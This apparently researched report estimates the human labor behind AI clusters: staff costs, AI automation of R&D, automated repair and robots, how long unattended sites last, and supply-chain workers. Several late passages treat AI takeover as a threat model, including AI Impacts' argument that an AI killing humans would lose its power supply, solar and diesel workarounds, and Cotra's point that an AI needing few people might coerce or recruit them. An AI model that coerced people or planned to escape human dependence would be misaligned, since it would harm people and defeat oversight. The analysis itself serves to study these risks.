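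If half of that, roughly $400 million, went to employees and contractors, it would pay for about 800 people at an assumed $500,000 each, including benefits and company shares. The true number could be much higher, since contractors who rate answers earn far less.

A company that stopped developing new models could manage with fewer people. If it kept 20 engineers on call, 50 more people to maintain and secure the software, and 30 to review misuse and respond to incidents, these 100 people would cost about $50 million a year at the same pay. They could keep an existing model in service, although its knowledge would gradually become outdated and it would fall behind competitors' models.

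| Item | Yearly cost | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement hardware | $1.0 billion | $0.83 billion to $1.67 billion |
| Electricity | $92 million | $55 million to $131 million |
| Staff on site | $12 million | $6 million to $38 million |
| Staff elsewhere | $400 million | $50 million (no new models) to $940 million (all other spending goes to people) |
| Time lost to failures (already included in the first two lines) | $110 million | $78 million to $607 million |

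The central estimates now add up to about $1.5 billion, and staff elsewhere account for more than a quarter of it. Their cost is the least certain item in the budget because it depends on what the company does with the cluster.

A company's staff can grow more slowly than its computing capacity without becoming less necessary. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold in a year while staff doubled, the company would have a fifth fewer people per accelerator but twice as many employees. Revenue growth is an even weaker guide to whether staff are still needed, since revenue also rises when a company raises its prices or sells the same model to more users. Finding out whether AI is replacing staff requires checking which work is done by people and which by AI.

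### How much of this work AI has taken over

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published measurements of themselves. Outsiders cannot repeat these measurements because they rely on internal records.

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

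The 26 percent figure describes how people and AI share the work, so it does not mean that Anthropic could do without 26 percent of its researchers. Someone still chooses the task and supervises the result. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky. If the AI that rates the work overlooks small corrections by people, the figure will be too high.

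Staff surveys would not settle the matter either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an earlier Anthropic report, cites research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

OpenAI measured whether its agents completed tasks researchers gave them. Over six months, more than half of the successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That figure covers only successes, so it understates the need for people. If agents succeeded at 60 percent of these tasks, they would complete fewer than 30 percent without help. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may most need a person to look at them.

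Even so, the amount of work OpenAI gives to agents has grown quickly. Before June 2026, its agents ran for less time in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) cautions that this measures the work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. Several agents may try the same problem, and some of their work is useless.

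Agents also add to the demand for computing. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth used over $7,000 a day, or over $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, but when agents take over work from people, some spending shifts from staff to hardware and electricity.

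High-level planning still makes up very little of what OpenAI's agents produce, and people decide which results to pursue and whether to release a model. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. The effect follows a rule called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole job becomes

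1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. Suppose writing code takes 80 percent of the time and review the other 20 percent. Making the writing ten times as fast speeds up the whole job 3.6 times. Even if the writing took no time at all, the job would be only five times as fast. To go beyond that, the company has to hire more reviewers, make review faster or let code into use that no person has checked.

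## Testing how much site work can be automated, and how long a site would last unattended

When a machine in a large cluster fails, the operator has to notice the fault, find the machine, take it out of the job, restart the job, repair the machine and put it back into service. For common faults, software now does everything except physical repairs. Unusual faults still need engineers at several of the other steps.

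| Step | Who does it now |
|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Software, often within a minute |
| Locate the machine | Software for most stops, engineers for silent data errors |
| Isolate it | Software, though some operators still do part of this by hand |
| Restart the job | Software first, engineers if that fails |
| Repair by hand | Technicians or the manufacturer |
| Return the machine to service | Software tests the machine and readmits it |

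### From fault to working machine

Without special monitoring, a training program detects most faults only after its machines have gone about ten minutes without a reply. ByteDance's inspection software checks the machines directly. Wan and colleagues report that it detects an operating system crash in 2 seconds, an unresponsive GPU in 10, a failed network card in 30 and a failed switch in 60. The example cluster costs about $2,080 a minute, so detecting a fault in 30 seconds instead of ten minutes saves nearly $20,000.

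The software then has to find one bad machine among thousands that have all stopped. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool at Meta that collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. When a job hangs, the tool works out which GPUs are waiting for which others and traces the delay to the ones causing it. The analysis takes less than 5 seconds, even with 32,000 GPUs. To test the tool, Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in dozens of jobs. It identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases and included it in a short list of possible causes in the rest.

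That test covered only faults that made a job hang, in jobs of a few hundred GPUs. Silent data errors are much harder to trace because the machine keeps running but produces wrong numbers. These errors caused 37 interruptions of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Engineers traced them to seven machines, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighboring numbers out of the model's 2 trillion had suddenly become enormous, and the engineers had to work out which machine held them. Meta has since built a test that repeats the same training steps under identical conditions, so that engineers can identify a machine that produces different results.

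Once the operator knows which server is faulty, it has to keep that server out of the job. Meta's software did this automatically for failing drives and GPUs. At the 504-GPU cluster that Lablup studied, staff gave suspect servers small jobs so that the scheduling software would not pick them for large ones. The cluster had 63 servers and its main job needed 60, so the job could not have started with four servers isolated.

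A technician usually sees a faulty server only if an automatic repair has failed. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) describes this sequence and simulates it for a job on 4,096 servers. Its standard case assumes that automatic repair handles 80 percent of faulty servers in two hours each and that the others wait two days for manual repair. These figures are hypothetical and do not come from Meta, where two of the three authors work. The simulation also allows for repairs that seem to succeed but leave the fault in place. Operators can record how often each server fails and retire the worst ones.

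*SIGMA* reports that Microsoft's automated process for testing a server and returning it to service could take as little as 5 hours, down from about 55, if a replacement were available immediately. In practice, Microsoft's team mostly had to wait for the outside company that serviced its accelerators, and faster software does little to shorten that wait.

### Automatic and manual restarts compared

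Lablup's study is one of the few to compare automatic recovery with recovery by people. When a training run failed, the software waited ten minutes before each retry, until training resumed or it reached a limit. Over 73 days, 4 of 12 such series of retries (33.3 percent) got training going again. Of 104 runs that people started by hand, 13 (12.5 percent) reached training.

The comparison favors the software because each chain contains many attempts, while each manual run counts as one. The 12 chains included 61 retries. If each successful chain ended with its first success, only 4 of those retries worked, or about 7 percent. One chain accounted for 30 of the failures, and leaving it out raises the success rate to 13 percent, almost the same as for people.

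The two methods probably also faced different problems. Staff may have started many of their runs while looking for a fault that no restart could fix. Most of the failed chains had software or network problems that trying again under the same conditions could not solve. With only 12 chains, the difference could also be due to chance. If both methods had the same success rate, the software would still do this much better about one time in 13.

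Automatic restarts may be more useful for saving time. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when the software restored training and 3.3 hours when people did. People often acted faster, with a median of 2 minutes between runs compared with 11 for the software. But they sometimes took hours to respond at night or on weekends, and one manual recovery took 53 hours. These medians come from only 4 automatic recoveries and 17 manual ones. Two of the automatic recoveries took over three hours because nobody had renewed the software licenses for replaced hardware, so the repaired servers could not rejoin the cluster.

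### Where automatic repair goes wrong

Automatic repair depends on several layers of software that pass information to one another. Sensors on the hardware report to firmware, the software built into each component. Management software uses those reports to diagnose faults, and a further layer orders repairs and moves jobs. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies 72,550 repair tickets that one very large operator collected over four years. Three of the four authors work at Meta.

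In 49 percent of the tickets, the fault involved more than one layer. Faults within a single layer took an average of 5.5 days to resolve, while those that involved all four took 36.5 days. Only 528 tickets involved all four layers, but these faults would cause the most trouble at an unattended site. The operator's standard tests had covered only about a fifth of the known routes by which a fault can spread.

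Kulkarni and colleagues also caused four faults on a new system to see how the software would respond. In one test, a faulty circuit board made some sensors stop sending readings. The health checks missed the fault because they examined only sensors that were still sending them. In another, the engineers made a component report overheating when its temperature was normal, and the monitoring software accepted the report without checking it. A third test simulated a coolant leak and an overheating GPU at the same time. The software treated them as unrelated and recommended two urgent repairs, although a leak can cause overheating. The software did well in the fourth test, detecting network errors that the firmware had failed to report.

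A wrong automatic response can also spread a fault. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study of hundreds of cloud outages, which found that automatic responses caused about 30 percent of the cascading failures. At a staffed site, someone can notice that a machine reported as overheating is cool and cancel the repair. An unattended site would need software that compares several sources of information before it acts.

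### Robots that work in data centers

Physical repair is the step that software cannot do without a robot. Robots already carry, inspect and count things in data centers, but those that handle cables and components are still being tested.

| Task | Company | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving server racks | Meta | In use |
| Tracking inventory | Meta | In use at several sites |
| Pressing power buttons | Meta | In use or on trial (reports differ) |
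| Patrolling and checking for heat | Novva | In use |
| Plugging in network cables | Meta | Supervised trial |
| Reseating components | Meta | Trial |
| Handling hard drives | Google | Trial or early use (reports differ) |
| Swapping whole servers | SoftBank | Special rack announced |

Most of the public information about Meta's trials comes from the magazine WIRED. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) lists Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB as the suppliers. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes two robots with two arms each, which have practiced cable work in Iowa under human supervision for about a year. In Ohio, Meta is testing a robot arm on a wheeled lift for jobs such as removing a component and pushing it firmly back in. Infobae's *Meta estaría probando robots para reparar servidores y conectar cables* (2026) reports that Meta is testing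 an ABB machine with a six-jointed arm at its Prometheus campus, which may be the same robot.

The simplest robot is a mechanical finger that presses the power button on small computers such as Mac minis when someone orders a restart remotely. tbreak reports that Meta's inventory robot cannot tell red indicator lights from green ones, so people still have to do some of the checks. Workers also complain that the robots spend too much time charging.

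One Meta employee guessed that robots could do 80 percent of the work, but news outlets differ on what the figure measures. Infobae reports it as up to 80 percent of some people's workload, and TechRadar as 80 percent of human roles. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* says such tasks fill 80 percent of many workers' days. If robots did 80 percent of the work of the example cluster's 50 server and network technicians, they would replace 40 people, a third of the site's staff, and save $4 million a year before the cost of the robots.

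Google's progress is also unclear. A Google vice president showed a video of the company's robots at an industry conference in 2024. Data Center Dynamics described Google as testing them on hard drives and other equipment, while RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) reports that Google had just begun deploying them. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have published how many repairs its robots complete without help.

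Patrol robots are further along. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) reports that robot dogs were guarding some of the largest US data centers by March 2026. At Novva's main site in Utah, they use thermal cameras to find overheating power equipment and alert technicians before it fails. *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* (Jacobs) puts the price of this model at $175,000 to $300,000 and the cost of a human guard at about $150,000 a year. The maker says most customers recover the cost within 18 months. People still repair the faults these robots find, and another maker says its outdoor patrol robots help guards rather than replace them.

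Robots work best with equipment designed for them. Machines have long moved backup tapes between shelves and drives, because every cartridge has the same shape and a fixed place. Robotics and Automation News reports that SoftBank is applying the same idea to servers with a cable-free rack, announced in September 2025, that would let robots install, remove and inspect them. An owner could automate much of the server work at a new site with such racks, but would have to replace the existing racks at an old one. The alternative is a robot that can handle equipment made for people. ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* reports that one US company plans to train humanoid robots at its data center in Michigan.

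### What operators let AI decide

A site without staff would also need software to make the decisions its engineers now make. Donnellan and colleagues asked data center operators what they would allow a properly trained AI system to do.

| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predict which equipment needs maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Write operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
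| Adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits | 35% | 31% |
| Change how power and cooling equipment is configured | 14% | 16% |
| None of the listed tasks | 6% | 9% |

Most operators would let AI advise them, but few would let it control equipment. That caution is reasonable, since a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an engineer's time, while a wrong switching command can cut power to a building. The survey did not specify what kind of AI it meant, and most of the operators surveyed run ordinary data centers, so companies that build AI may be more willing. Operators also have little evidence to judge by. According to Donnellan and colleagues, few organizations have used AI built for data centers, and those that have rarely publish the results for fear of losing an advantage.

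The share of operators who named fewer human mistakes as a benefit of AI also fell, from 51 percent in 2025 to 40 percent in 2026. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) warns that workers who rely on AI tools can lose their skills. Software takes over the common faults first, and those are the ones people learn from. The remaining faults tend to be rare and difficult, like Meta's silent data errors, and staff would have to deal with them after less practice. A partly automated site could therefore run well for years and still do worse in an emergency.

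### How fast an unrepaired cluster shrinks

Suppose the example cluster kept its power, cooling and software but lost everyone who does hand repairs. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, each server has an average of 0.84 interruptions a year. If a share h of these need hand repair, the share of servers still working after t years is

e^(−0.84 × h × t).

Half of the servers are gone after 0.83/h years. The table also gives the time until the cluster loses a tenth of its capacity, which an owner might treat as the end of normal service.

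| Share of interruptions that need hand repair | A tenth of servers gone | Half of servers gone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 months | 8.3 years |
| 25% | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 3 months | 1.7 years |

The share of failures that need hand repair is uncertain, and the published figures mostly give upper limits. *Leto* cites a report on 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a separate study of a 256-GPU system, restarts could resolve 73 percent. At most, then, 77 percent of failures needed hand repair in the first case and 27 percent in the second. The actual shares were probably well below those limits, because some of the remaining machines would have needed only a reset.

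In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, about 60 percent of interruptions fell into categories that are plainly hardware, but many of these did not need a new part. GPU memory was the largest category, and *Leto* explains that modern GPUs can often block off a damaged area of memory and keep working after a restart. A faulty machine may also cause several interruptions before anyone removes it. Seven machines caused all 37 interruptions from numerical errors, so the number of repairs needed was at most seven, or 19 percent of the number of interruptions.

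Lablup's records point to a similar share. Ten of its GPU failures came with an error code, and for eight of them the recommended response was a restart or reset. In the other two, a GPU had lost contact with its server, and Lablup recommends a reboot in one place and a call for support in another.

IBM's failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month suggests a faster decline, since *ReviveMoE* reports that many of these failures needed repair by the manufacturer. If the percentages refer to servers and every failure put one permanently out of service, half the servers would be gone in 1.1 to 2.9 years. If only half of the failures were permanent, it would take 2.3 to 5.7 years.

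A share of 25 percent is a reasonable central guess, and at that share the example cluster would lose half its servers in about 3.3 years. The formula assumes that all servers are equally likely to fail and that the failure rate stays constant. In practice, a few bad servers cause a large part of the failures, so losses would slow once those servers were gone. Aging would speed them up, and a broken network switch could cut off many healthy servers at once.

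### Sites built without repair

An owner could plan for these losses by installing enough spare servers at the start. Even sites with technicians normally keep spares. Pattabiraman and colleagues simulated a job on 4,096 servers that needed a pool of only 4,160, or 1.6 percent extra, because repaired servers kept returning. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of data from a US research system to project that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent more machines than their work requires.

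Without repair, a site needs enough spares to replace every server it loses over its life. If 10 percent of interruptions disabled a server, the example cluster would lose about 5,200 servers in five years, even if its spares stayed switched off and undamaged until needed. At $400,000 each, the spares would cost $2.1 billion, or $420 million a year, compared with $12 million a year for the site's entire staff. If 25 percent of interruptions disabled a server, the spares would cost more than the original cluster.

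Never repairing the machines therefore makes financial sense only if they fail much less often or are very hard to reach. Microsoft tested the first possibility with Project Natick. In 2018 it sealed 864 servers in a steel container filled with dry nitrogen and sank it off Scotland's Orkney Islands, where it stayed on the seabed for two years. Microsoft reported that the servers failed at one eighth the rate of similar ones on land. Its researchers thought this was probably because nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does and nobody was there to bump into the equipment.

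With one eighth of the losses, the example cluster would need about 660 spares at the 10 percent share. They would cost $52 million a year, still more than four times the site's payroll. It is also unclear whether Natick's result would hold for AI hardware. The container held ordinary servers that drew about a quarter of a megawatt in total, while accelerators run much hotter and need more complicated cooling. Microsoft has since ended the project.

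Data centers in orbit are the clearest case of machines that people can hardly reach. Google announced an orbital project called Suncatcher in late 2025, and other companies have similar plans. The design study *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) relies on robots to repair such machines. A machine similar to a tape library would pull out a failed computing cartridge, insert a new one and test its connections. Robot arms would replace batteries and cooling parts, and small flying robots would look for leaks.

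The study calls for two arms that can each reach every critical part, or one arm that can move the other, because nobody could come to free a jammed robot. Rockets would still have to deliver new cartridges once the spares ran out. These are requirements for a future system, and nobody has yet shown that such robots can keep a data center of this size working.

### What would stop the site first

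Something all the servers depend on would probably fail long before half the servers did. Software would be the first problem for a synchronous training job. The example cluster has about 29 interruptions a day, and at Meta's rates, roughly 3.6 of them would come from software bugs or numerical errors, which often need an engineer. Even if restarting got the job past nine out of ten of these, one would still stop it about every three days. Inference could continue longer.

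Cooling and power equipment would usually last longer than that. Engineers install spare units, but these keep a site running only if someone repairs the first failure before a second one happens. Suppose a building needs four cooling pumps and has five, and each fails on average once in five years, so one of the five fails about once a year. If technicians repair it within a day, the chance that another fails in the meantime is about 0.2 percent, and the building runs short of cooling roughly once in 450 years. Without repairs, it runs short after about two and a quarter years. A single event, such as a storm, can also disable several units at once, as happened at Abilene.

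Donnellan and colleagues report that power problems are the leading cause of damaging outages, at 56 percent. In the same survey, 47 percent of organizations had an outage in the past three years. If outages occur at random, that is about one every five years for each organization. Most were minor, but those organizations had staff who could reset a breaker or switch to another supply. At an unattended site, the same fault could last indefinitely unless software could restore the power. Only 16 percent of operators would let AI make that kind of change.

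If the grid failed, the example cluster's generators would burn about 900,000 liters of diesel a day at full power, or around 30 tanker trucks' worth, assuming 4 kilowatt-hours per liter. Tanks with two days' supply would then run dry unless people delivered more. A site with its own gas plant, like Abilene, does not need trucks, but it depends on a pipeline and on the workers who run the turbines.

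How long the site keeps grid power depends on whether grid workers are still on the job. If only the data center is unstaffed, they continue to balance supply and repair lines, and the site might keep its power for months or years. If nobody is working anywhere, power plants shut down one by one as they develop faults or run out of fuel, and nobody restarts them. No one has tested how long a large grid would last in that situation, but a few days or weeks seems more plausible than years.

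The research group AI Impacts uses this dependence to argue that an AI that killed all humans would probably destroy itself too, because people run the power plants and make the replacement parts. An AI could learn to do this work first, but AI Impacts expects it would have to practice on real equipment, where people could notice. One reader objected that AI Impacts overstates the difficulties by ignoring obvious ways to reduce them.

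The objection partly holds for electricity. If the example cluster switched off nine tenths of its servers and its cooling load fell in proportion, two days of diesel would last 20 days. A solar farm with batteries would need no fuel. To supply 150 megawatts day and night, it would need roughly 600 megawatts of panels, if they averaged a quarter of their rated power, and about 2,100 megawatt-hours of storage for a 14-hour night. At a tenth of the load, 60 megawatts of panels and 210 megawatt-hours of storage would be enough, plus extra for cloudy weather. A small part of the cluster could then run for months or years, until its cooling, batteries or power electronics failed.

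## Tracing the workers behind the chips, power and buildings

A robot that replaced failed cooling pumps would keep the site running only until the spare pumps ran out. At one failure a year, as in the building with five pumps, ten spares would last about ten years. After that, machines would have to make the pumps too. A pump contains a motor, bearings, seals and an electronic controller, which usually come from different factories. The machines in those factories also wear out and need parts.

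The hardware and electricity prices in the example cluster's budget already cover the pay of the people who work in these factories and in the mines and power plants that supply them. Because the budget doesn't list their pay separately, an owner can easily overlook these workers.

### From a new accelerator back to the mine

Suppose the example cluster needs one new accelerator. The table follows it backward from the finished server.

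| Step | Work of machines | Work of people |
|---|---|---|
| Server assembly | Placing components on circuit boards | Fitting cables and coolant lines, final tests |
| Packaging and memory | Stacking and joining chips | Supplying parts, handling chemicals, repairs |
| Chip factory | Processing, transport, scheduling | Maintaining equipment, solving new production problems |
| Lithography machines | Printing circuit patterns on wafers | Building, installing and servicing the machines |
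| Wafers | Growing, slicing and polishing silicon crystals | Maintaining furnaces, checking quality |
| Mines | Drilling, digging and hauling | Blasting, repairs, clearing breakdowns |

The accelerator reaches the server factory as a finished package of processor and memory. According to Epoch AI, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron ship high-bandwidth memory to TSMC, which joins it to the processor. Micron's *Corporate profile* lists 55,000 employees and 13 manufacturing sites. SK Hynix hired 3,201 people in 2025, 3.4 times as many as the year before, and Edaily (2026) attributes the increase to new production capacity. New memory factories therefore still need many more workers, however automated they are.

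TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, including 44,690 professionals and 24,917 technicians. Its revenue grew by 32 percent during the year and its workforce by 8 percent, but the number of technicians rose by only 2 percent. Higher prices may explain part of the revenue growth, so these figures don't show how much more each person produced. The employee counts also leave out contractors, such as TSMC's more than 1,800 outside security staff.

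The factory prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. One of them weighs 165 tons. In 2025, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, the company had over 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, and sold 535 systems of all types. A current model can process 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for an earlier one.

ASML continues to maintain and upgrade its machines after delivery. This work brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's sales, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes the growth in this business mainly to the larger number of machines in use and their heavier workload. The need for service therefore grows even in a year when ASML sells no more machines than before. ASML reports that its field engineers use AI to diagnose machines and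 that this makes preventive maintenance more efficient.

The chipmaker TSMC lists 25 major suppliers of materials, five each for blank wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases and polishing supplies. The wafer makers need purified silicon, which starts as quartz from a mine, and the other suppliers also depend on mines and refineries. In the interview by Cotra and Lee, Lee gives the example of a resource that comes from a particular mine in Chile. Even if machines do 99 percent of the work there, someone has to be at the mine to do the rest.

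### How automated chip factories are

Software and machines already handle most routine production in a modern chip factory. At TSMC, an automatic transport system carries wafers between machines, and AI helps decide which machine processes which wafers next. The company also uses AI to detect equipment failures and inspect wafers for defects.

In 2021, a TSMC executive said that only equipment engineers had to be in the company's chip plants during the pandemic. Others could supervise production from elsewhere in Taiwan or even from the United States. The executive also said that each plant had 2,000 to 5,000 machines, and that AI handled all production and machine adjustment for the company's newest chips at the time. Zafar's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help* reports these remarks, citing the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

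Equipment engineers maintain the machines, so self-maintenance would have to replace their work. The executive's account omits what the technicians did, although they make up more than a quarter of TSMC's staff. It also covers where people worked rather than how many the company needed, and a plant still depends on an engineer who supervises it from home.

Dong-Ilbo's *‘AI 공장장’이 반도체 설계-제조 총괄… 숙련공 노하우도 익힌다* (2026) reports that SK Hynix wants AI to run its first factory in Yongin, South Korea, due to open in 2027, without human intervention. In the company's existing factories, AI mostly fine-tunes the production process. Robots there already lift heavy objects and handle toxic materials, and the company says related accidents have fallen by 75 percent.

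A month later, an SK Hynix vice president said the company aimed to have a self-running factory by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK하이닉스 "2030년까지 '자율형 팹' 구축"…엔비디아 플랫폼으로 'AI 두뇌' 만든다* (2026). The two dates are compatible if the Yongin factory opens with human staff and needs fewer later. The vice president also said that AI had cut the time for tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than half.

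*SK하이닉스, 2030년 '자율형 팹' 구축 선언…'생산·제조 혁신' 추진* (Kim, 2026) lists the jobs SK Hynix wants to automate further with robots: supplying parts, handling chemicals and maintaining equipment. People presumably still do much of this work. *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance to pave way for unmanned chip fabs* (Chen, November 2026) reported that the three memory makers were still working on a shared standard for charging factory robots, which suggests that preparations for factories without staff are at an early stage.

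### Power plants, power lines and construction

In a power plant, control software adjusts the turbines from moment to moment, while operators start and stop units and respond to alarms. On the grid, software helps balance supply and demand, but crews have to drive out to repair broken lines. Unlike repair crews, control-room staff could in principle work elsewhere, as TSMC's engineers did.

The number of workers needed to generate power depends on the source. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, reports that a gas plant needs about a third as many permanent workers as an onshore wind farm of comparable capacity with batteries. Wind farms need people to inspect turbines, repair blades and service gearboxes over 25 to 30 years. The comparison counts only direct jobs at the plant, so it leaves out the workers who drill for gas and maintain the pipelines.

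According to Latitude Media, the most automated data centers have 25 to 40 operators per 100 megawatts. At that rate, the example cluster would need 38 to 60. Its staff list has 120 people, but Latitude Media's figures may leave out guards and other support staff.

Construction needs far more people for a shorter time. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimates that each new megawatt takes 5 person-years of skilled trade work for the data center, 6 for power generation and 0.05 for transmission lines. At that rate, 150 megawatts would take about 1,660 person-years, or about 830 people working for two years.

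CSIS considers the shortage of skilled workers a limit on AI construction alongside chips, money and power. It projects that the United States will need 63,000 to 140,000 skilled workers beyond normal growth, depending on how widely businesses adopt AI. An apprenticeship takes four to five years, and many experienced workers are close to retirement. (CSIS gives the share of construction workers aged 55 or over as nearly a fifth in one passage and a quarter in another.)

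The national figures for electricians are less alarming. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their employment to grow by 9 percent between 2024 and 2034, with 81,000 openings a year, many of them to replace people who leave the occupation. CSIS estimates that a megawatt of AI data center takes about 1,800 hours of electricians' work. At that rate, building 50 gigawatts would take 90 million hours, or 9,000 electricians working full time for five years. That number of electricians is a ninth of one year's openings. Power plants would need additional electricians.

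Labor shortages are more likely to delay particular sites than to limit construction nationwide, because many projects compete for workers in the same few regions. CSIS expects the worst effects in those regions, though it acknowledges that specialized workers can relocate over time. SemiAnalysis forecasts more data center space than chips to fill it by the end of 2028, which suggests that construction labor will not be the main limit nationally. Both could be right, since one site can wait months for a crew even when the country as a whole builds enough.

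AI companies can also afford to outbid other employers. The example cluster would need 270,000 hours of electricians' work, costing about $16 million at $60 an hour. Leaving its computing hardware idle for a month would waste about $83 million. An owner would pay the electricians double to avoid that delay, so a shortage of electricians might delay the construction of housing or hospitals before it delayed AI.

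### How to count the workers without counting them twice

Adding up the payrolls of every supplier would greatly overstate the labor behind AI. TSMC also makes chips for phones and cars, and ASML sells machines to many chipmakers. The usual remedy is to assign each supplier's workers to AI in proportion to the share of its output that AI buys:

workers assigned to AI = supplier's workers × share of output that goes to AI.

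For a supplier further back, the shares have to be multiplied. If TSMC buys 30 percent of ASML's output and uses 40 percent of its own capacity for AI, then 12 percent of ASML's workers count toward AI through TSMC.

The following example uses the companies' real headcounts, but every share is an assumption.

| Company | Employees | Assumed share for AI | Assigned to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 90,557 | 40% | 36,200 |
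| Micron | 55,000 | 25% | 13,800 |
| ASML, through TSMC | 44,000 | 30% × 40% = 12% | 5,300 |
| ASML, through Micron | 44,000 | 10% × 25% = 2.5% | 1,100 |
| Total | About 190,000 in the three companies | | 56,400 |

The two ASML rows cover machines for different customers, so they do not count anyone twice. Adding another row for "ASML workers who serve the AI industry" would count workers twice. National input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, apply the same method to a whole economy.

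One unnamed customer accounted for 19 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025. If that customer bought only AI chips, dividing TSMC's workforce by revenue share would attribute about 17,000 workers to those chips. This method probably overstates the labor involved, because AI chips probably bring in more money per hour of work than older, simpler chips. Wafer counts or hours of machine time would be a better measure, where the company publishes them.

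Power workers are easy to double-count or miss. The governor of Maine credited a planned data center in the town of Jay with 100 permanent jobs. Latitude Media points out that this figure would include people who run the project's own solar and hydroelectric plants. An analyst who also listed those workers under "power generation" would count them twice. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building 2.3 gigawatts of gas plants for a Meta data center, and the plants' workers appear in Entergy's job figures, so anyone who looked only at Meta's announcement would miss them.

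Construction workers leave when they finish, so their work should be spread over the life of what they build. Over 12 to 20 years, the example cluster's 750 person-years of data center construction average 38 to 63 people. Over 25 to 30 years, the 900 person-years for power generation add another 30 to 36. The total is roughly 70 to 100 people at any time, somewhat fewer than the 120 who work on site.

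### How many people AI needs today

A count of this kind measures how much labor AI uses, which can be much less than the number of people it needs. If phone makers stopped buying from TSMC, the company could not lay off everyone who had worked on phone chips. A factory making only AI chips would still need someone who could repair each type of machine, even if the machines ran less often.

In the interview by Cotra and Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. She says she doesn't know the number, and Lee agrees but gives no count of his own. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and track how the number changes. She thinks the number matters for judging whether AI could take over, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might be able to coerce or recruit them.

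Spending gives a rough check on her guess. If half of the roughly $730 billion that the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026 reached workers as pay, it would cover 18 million full-time jobs at $20,000 a year or 6 million at $60,000. Not all of the money is for AI, and much of it pays for expansion, so running the existing systems should take fewer people. Other companies' spending would raise the total.

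Tens of millions is therefore a high estimate of full-time jobs, unless most of the workers earn low wages. It is more plausible as a count of everyone whose work AI depends on, including people who mostly serve other customers. A crew that repairs a power line to a city and a data center might spend only a tenth of its time on AI, but the data center needs the whole crew when the line fails. The count would be larger if it included the farmers and doctors these workers depend on.

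Automation may reduce the number of workers more slowly than it reduces the work. Lee argues that the remaining tasks are spread over so many places that thousands of people could not cover them. If the chain includes 50,000 mines, factories, power plants and repair depots, and each needs one person present at all hours, staffing each post with five people would take 250,000 people, even with machines doing nearly everything.

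### Closure and the last few percent

In 1980, a NASA study considered a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself from local materials. The engineers used the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that such a factory can make. A factory with 90 percent closure makes 90 percent of its parts and imports the rest.

Imports limit how much the factory can grow. With closure c and a stock of imported parts S, it can build

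S / (1 − c)

of new machinery before it has to stop. A stock of 1,000 tons is enough for 10,000 tons of machines at 90 percent closure, 100,000 tons at 99 percent and a million tons at 99.9 percent. Each step is a large improvement, but the factory still stops when the imports run out. Only complete closure removes the limit.

The figure also depends on whether the engineers measure it by weight or by types of parts. Chips weigh very little, so a factory could make 99 percent of a robot by weight and still be unable to make its processor. To make that too, it would need its own version of TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and their thousands of suppliers. By types of parts, an industry that needs 10,000 and can make 99 percent of them lacks 100, and lacking any one of those could stop production.

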